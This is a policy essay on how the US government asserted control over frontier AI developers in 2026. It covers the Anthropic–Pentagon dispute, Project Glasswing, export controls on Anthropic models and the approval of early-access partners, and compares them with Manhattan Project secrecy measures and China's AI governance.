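American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

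Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use. He also told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, sided with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the military cannot plan around a model it depends on if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

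On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before.

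The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government's whole justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. Officials had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, then conceded that it had no such access. Their remaining argument was that a company so critical of them in the press could not be trusted. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its powers under the supply chain law. She also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, because the Defense Production Act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

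The federal appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the second law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which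 was still open in November.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its purchases, including as a subcontractor, but under Lin's ruling it cannot bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

Groves never had this argument with a contractor. DuPont set conditions on how it would build and run Hanford, but it had no say over the bombs because the government owned the plutonium. The Pentagon was buying the use of Claude, which Anthropic still owned, so the company could attach terms. But Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the military and could not directly see what the military did with Claude.

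### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, while it was fighting the Pentagon, Anthropic announced that it would not release its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anyone with the model could have used such flaws to attack computer systems.

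Anthropic instead gave the model to organizations that could repair the software. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in fields such as power, water and health care, across more than 15 countries. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and repairing them had become harder than finding them. The company expected many competitors to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

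Anthropic consulted US officials about the programme, but it picked the members and set the security requirements itself. A private company was therefore deciding which power and water companies could look for their own weaknesses first. Governments usually want a say in such decisions, and the White House was ready to have its say the same day.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text, which sets out a voluntary process in three steps:

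- A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
- The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
- The developer and the government together select the partners who will have early access.

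This order gives the government privileged access and a say in choosing the next users. The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. The order also specifies that none of this authorises a mandatory licence. According to Chatham House, an earlier version reportedly had a 90-day period, which was shortened because of lobbying.

Trump gave agencies 60 days to design the process, which they called the framework. Three days later he issued a national security memorandum that addressed the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, its central requirement is that agencies ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on.

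The government asks for less in the memorandum than it did in OSRD's short-form patent clause, because the company keeps the model and the government gets dependable use of it.

### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, passed requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards, went to selected partners.

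At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, called the order the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

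The administration presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks considered the weakness serious and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety. Another official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. A third blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

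Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the evidence it had seen involved minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point about other models in an open letter.

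Other critics asked why the government had singled out Anthropic. Hegseth added to their suspicion by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, was baffled that officials would loosen controls on chip exports to China and then cut allies off from Anthropic's models. Some people blamed the company. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had brought this on himself with "fear mongering".

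Amodei had written two days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, so the two sides agreed on that principle. Outsiders cannot settle who was right about the danger, because the Commerce Department published neither its evidence nor its criteria. The complaint about procedure is easier to judge. A government can have good reason to keep the details of a weakness secret, but that does not explain why companies could not know in advance what would lead to a shutdown.

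The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes changing the procedure for emergency orders so that the government must write down its finding of broad, continuing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order lapse after 30 days unless it has new evidence. These changes would still allow a shutdown like the one in June.

### Is using a model an export?

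The legal tool was an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, whereas the bureau would usually publish a proposed rule and take comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

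Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that officials cited a regulation in the letter on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. They did not explain which military-intelligence uses worried them. They also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

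The letter could reach people inside the United States because of the rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a German colleague who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to Germany. But the engineer has to release the technology itself or its source code, and it is not obvious that a customer who types a question into Claude receives either. The answer depends on what the government is trying to control:

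- **The weights.** These are the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release. Customers never receive them.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped a foreigner build a controlled hacking tool might therefore count. But officials restricted two whole models, not particular kinds of answer.
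- **Remote use.** The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it decided in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not reach it.

The government's best reply is that remote use can transfer some of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code of an ordinary program from the finished version, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished version as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

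Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. The department had a good case for keeping model weights from foreign employees, but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users, who made up nearly all of those affected. A company sued on 23 June, arguing that remote use is not a release. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide the question.

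Export controls are not supposed to affect Americans, but this one did for nineteen days because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. If AI companies start checking nationality, a similar order could cut off the rest of the world without affecting American customers. The government would then lose much less support at home.

### GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

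On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted American partners. The same day, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 would go first to partners approved by the government, with a wider release some weeks later. OpenAI had agreed to this at the administration's request, not under an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

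The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for these models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

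Together, these events gave the government more power over model releases than the June order did. No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

### Who chooses the first users

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a mid-July CNBC report that the administration was now dictating which organizations got early access to frontier models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval under a scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, which matched the June order's statement that it created no licensing requirement.

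Both descriptions could be accurate. A company may be legally free to ignore the government's list but afraid to do so, especially if Lutnick can reimpose export controls. Drug companies also agreed to let OSRD hand out their penicillin during the war, but they faced no comparable threat, and the arrangement faded as penicillin became plentiful. Early access to AI models, however, will stay scarce as long as developers keep producing stronger ones, so the government could keep choosing the first users indefinitely.

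The framework was due on 1 August. A few days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working with the companies on secret safety measures and that members of Congress had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

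Releases continued in the meantime. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals. It kept the division between public and restricted models when it released version 5.2 in November.

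By December the general public could therefore use a version of the strongest models on sale, and the restrictions applied mainly to their most dangerous abilities. A developer can sell a model for ordinary work while blocking most of its help with hacking, an option the Manhattan Project lacked because nobody could sell a safe version of the bomb.

### Government agencies and allies

Most of the early users are private organizations. About 200 companies and other organizations had access to Mythos models by June, and many of them run systems that the government depends on. The June order also directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

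The government also uses frontier models. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House. But the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which had blacklisted Anthropic. In June, Nextgov reported that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute. The headline of that report also appears in Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The NSA thus lost some of its access to one of the strongest models, even though its director decides which models are powerful enough to need review. Groves could not have lost access in this way, because his suppliers worked in plants that the government owned.

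Allied governments had even less control over their access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, alongside the US government and private testers. The letter of 12 June barred foreign nationals from access, with no exception for allied officials or safety testers. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

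Officials at the G7 summit later that month discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to advanced models. By early July, Anthropic was working with the US government to extend Mythos to partners abroad. It is unclear how secure that access is, because the framework has not been published.

After the United States excluded Britain from its atomic work in 1946, the British government built its own bomb. European politicians reacted similarly to the June shutdown. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". But a European country that wanted its own frontier model would need large numbers of American-designed chips, and many organizations would probably find it easier to use Chinese open-weight models. If so, cutting off allies to protect a lead over China could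 help Chinese developers win customers.

Just Security points out an inconsistency in the American position. Trump's June memorandum requires that no company be able to switch off an AI system that American forces rely on. A week later, his administration made a company switch off models that allied governments were using to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

### How China directs its AI companies

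China's leading AI developers are also mostly private, but the state has more ways to direct them. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials tested models with long lists of politically sensitive questions. These rules let the state control which of these services reach the Chinese public, but they mainly concern models' output and exempt systems not offered to the public in mainland China.

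The Chinese government also has influence inside the country's AI companies. State-backed investors hold stakes of about 1%, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and these come with a board seat. A 2017 law obliges all organizations to support national intelligence work, which could give the state privileged access to a model whenever it asked. In January 2025 the government helped set up an AI investment fund worth about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

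Some of the Chinese government's direction of AI is informal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Groves had similarly required his permission for travel between the Manhattan Project's sites. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but the chips were not good enough, and it went back to Nvidia's for training despite the government's preference.

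Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and the Chinese government has let them. So although China controls its AI companies more tightly than the United States does, it has less control over where their models go.

### The 2026 measures beside their wartime counterparts

Several of the 2026 measures resemble the early, improvised phase of nuclear secrecy more than the Army programme that followed. That early phase mixed voluntary silence, review and compulsory orders. The US government used a similar range of measures on AI in about four months, though in a different order and without taking over the industry. Most of them are the kind of measure that Cheng and Katzke expected officials to try before taking ownership.

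Ownership would also be very expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion in mid-2026, over seven times the cost of matching the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending as a share of the economy. That figure covers only one company and excludes any chips or data centres it rents from others.

| Measure in 2026 | Wartime counterpart | Degree of state control |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", backed by the supply chain designation | Groves telling Szilard to sign over his reactor rights or leave | Privileged access, which Anthropic refused |
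| Project Glasswing, as Anthropic first ran it | Szilard and Turner holding back their own papers | None, because the company chose the users |
| Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Breit's committee reading papers before publication | Privileged access |
| Memorandum of 5 June on military AI contracts | OSRD's short-form patent clause | Privileged access |
| Commerce Department's letter of 12 June | Secrecy orders on private inventors | Gatekeeping |
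| Limited release of GPT-5.6 and reported government approval of partner lists | OSRD's distribution of scarce penicillin | Gatekeeping, with the companies' consent |
| No measure | Government-owned plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | Ownership |
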